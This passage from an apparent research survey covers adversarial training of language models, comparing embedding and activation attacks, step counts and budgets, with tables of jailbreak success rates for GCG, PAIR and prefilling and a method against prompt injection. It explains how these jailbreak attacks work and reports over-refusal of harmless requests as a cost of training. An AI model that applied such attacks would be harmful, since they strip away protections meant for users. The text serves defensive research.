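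Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. If each step of a multi-step attack uses a new random selection, the attack computes every gradient on a slightly different network. Keeping the same selection for all three steps raised the CoLA score from 69.3 to 71.1 and the RTE score from 87.1 to 88.1.

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness by running 2,000 steps of PGD on the embeddings. On CoLA, the median rise in loss was 0.0006 for the ordinary model, 0.0128 after PGD training and 0.0001 after FreeLB training. Different random starts led to almost the same loss, as they had on images. They did not test attacks that produce text.

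### Ten steps on the embeddings of a chat model

Xhonneux and colleagues used embedding attacks to make chat models refuse harmful requests more reliably. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a fixed refusal. The attack perturbs the request's embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely. Training then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

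A model can minimize this loss by refusing everything. One version of the method, CAT, therefore adds seven ordinary conversations for every harmful example. The other, CAPO, needs none because its loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Both use ten signed gradient steps. The step size is 0.001 for the two smaller models and 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter ones. The attack can change each token's embedding by at most 0.05 to 0.3 times the average embedding length, depending on the model. For CAT on Gemma and Phi-3, the main text gives this limit as 0.1, but the list of settings gives 0.3. The paper does not describe a random start or restarts.

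The next table shows how often two text attacks succeeded before and after training. GCG, the token search used in R2D2, appends tokens to a request, while PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. The last two columns show the model's usefulness, measured by the share of 40 harmless requests it answered and its score out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
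|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | before | 70% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-Mini | before | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | before | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
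| Zephyr 7B | before | 75% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |

Robustness to small embedding changes carried over to text attacks, but unevenly. After training, PAIR still succeeded on most requests to Mistral, and CAT did not change its success rate on Phi-3. All the trained models scored lower on MT-Bench. The attack success rates come from 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The attack used in training does contribute to robustness, since training Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attack lowered GCG's success by just one request.

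Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma with CAPO using a single attack step equal in size to the full perturbation budget. GCG then succeeded on three of 40 requests (7.5%), compared with seven (17.5%) after ten-step training, a difference that could easily be chance. The one-step model lost slightly more on general knowledge tests, for example 2.5 points instead of 1.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

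This result is encouraging for one-step training, but it covers only one model and one attack. The evaluation lacks the usual check for catastrophic overfitting, a multi-step attack on the one-step model's embeddings. The GCG result makes a complete collapse unlikely, because GCG does not depend on gradients alone but also tests candidates by their actual loss.

The evidence on the budget is harder to use because the main text associates larger budgets with more robustness and less usefulness, while the appendix describes the opposite trend for the same sweep. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, and concludes that embedding attacks are a good substitute for GCG. However, the p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models.

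When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the budget, the embedding attack broke every model, which is at least some evidence against gradient masking. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) compared defences using 500-step embedding attacks, and without a restriction these also nearly always succeeded against every defence. The successful embeddings had almost the same length and direction as the originals, so a limit on length would have been a poor way to vary the attack's strength. The paper instead limited how many of the numbers in each embedding the attacker could change, for example to 112 of 3,584.

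### Attacks on internal activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the perturbation deeper into the model. They reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, so perturbing them might trigger unwanted behaviour more directly. For jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer harmful requests, their PGD attack perturbs activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate Euclidean budget for each layer. The attack changes activations only at the prompt positions.

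One experiment on Llama 3 8B compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training that also used embedding and activation attacks. A GPT-4o-based grader scored attack success.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
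| Ordinary requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Prefilling attacks supply the beginning of the model's answer. The attacks reduced all three success rates and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. A different grader classified attacks as successful much more often, but comparisons between methods were similar.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose the budget by a sweep and found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. They did not compare step counts, and their compute figures indicate only roughly how many steps they used. Compared with refusal training alone, training with the attacks took nine times as many passes, which implies at least eight steps by the K + 1 count, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many.

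*Latent Adversarial Training* is still a standard baseline. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) compares against both it and ReFAT, which removes a single refusal-associated direction from the activations and so avoids a gradient search over many possible perturbations. Researchers now also evaluate usefulness more closely. The 2026 paper measures refusals of harmless but risky-looking requests separately from general helpfulness.

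Other recent work mostly varies where the perturbation is applied and how large it is. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), training was most effective when the attack targeted the middle layers of Qwen3-8B (layers 8 to 16). Larger perturbation budgets kept lowering attack success, but the gains were small above a budget of 1.

Step settings still differ widely, even within one paper. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains a film-review classifier with eight attack steps from a random start, each a fifth of the budget. Another configuration uses ten steps of 0.005 within a budget of 0.05. The steps add up to 1.6 times the budget in the first configuration and exactly the budget in the second, so neither attack could cross the allowed set from one side to the other. The paper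 does not present the two configurations as a test of step count, and it does not test step count separately.

### Five steps or ten

*SecPO* (2026) compares five-step and ten-step attacks in training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing. Each training example gets ten extra embeddings that the attack can change freely. For every example, these start as the embeddings of the same ten common words, such as "the" and "and". The attack then adjusts them to make the model more likely to follow the injected instruction, and training teaches the model to prefer the safe response.

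Training Llama 3.1 8B with ten attack steps led to lower attack success than training with five, at all three positions tested for the extra embeddings. This consistency makes chance a less likely explanation than it would be for a single pair of runs.

The ten-step attack could also move farther than the five-step attack. Both used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, with a step size of 0.0005. Each step changes a number by roughly that amount at most, so five steps can change it by about 0.0025 and ten by about 0.005. Testing five steps of 0.001, which can cover about the same distance as ten of 0.0005, would show whether the extra gradients helped or only the extra distance. The same question arose for four and eight steps on CIFAR-10.

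### A perturbation kept across batches

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use an attack to explain a language model rather than defend it. They split the weight matrices of a small model into thousands of simple parts, aiming for each input to need only a few. If the other parts are unnecessary for an input, removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, should barely change the output. Random removals were too weak a test of this, so the attack looks for the most damaging combination, and training adjusts the parts to withstand it.

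For each part, the attack sets a value between 0 and 1 that determines how much of that part is removed when the part is unnecessary. During training, the attack updates these values three times per batch, using Adam with a step size of 0.01, and carries them over to the next batch. Three updates move a value by about 0.03, so crossing the range takes more than 30 batches. If the attack started from random values in every batch, three updates would leave them close to random. Free adversarial training also carried its perturbation over between batches, but each of its steps was as large as the maximum perturbation allowed.

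For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start the attack from new values on every batch and take more steps. They consider the persistent attack efficient but "not principled", because it might get stuck during training in a local extremum where its loss is no longer informative. This is a known risk of testing a network with the attack it was trained against, but they do not report that it happened.

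The damage is measured as KL divergence, which is zero when the altered model predicts the same probabilities as the original. At the end of training, the divergence was 0.57 under the persistent attack.

| Steps in the new attack | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the attack with 160 steps makes the predictions worse than uniform guessing. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends keeping the number of steps times the step size at about 2, which is twice the full range of a value. If the evaluations in the table followed this rule, the attacks could all move a value the same total distance, and the growing damage came from finer adjustment.

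A correct split could still fail a sufficiently precise attack, so withstanding the 320-step attack is not the goal. Many unnecessary parts each add a little noise to the output. This noise normally cancels out, but an attack could change the output by keeping only the parts whose noise points in the same direction. To make this harder, the evaluation attack must use the same values for every input in a batch, so it tends to find flaws that affect many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that deeper models may need more than three updates per batch in training, but they do not compare different numbers of updates.
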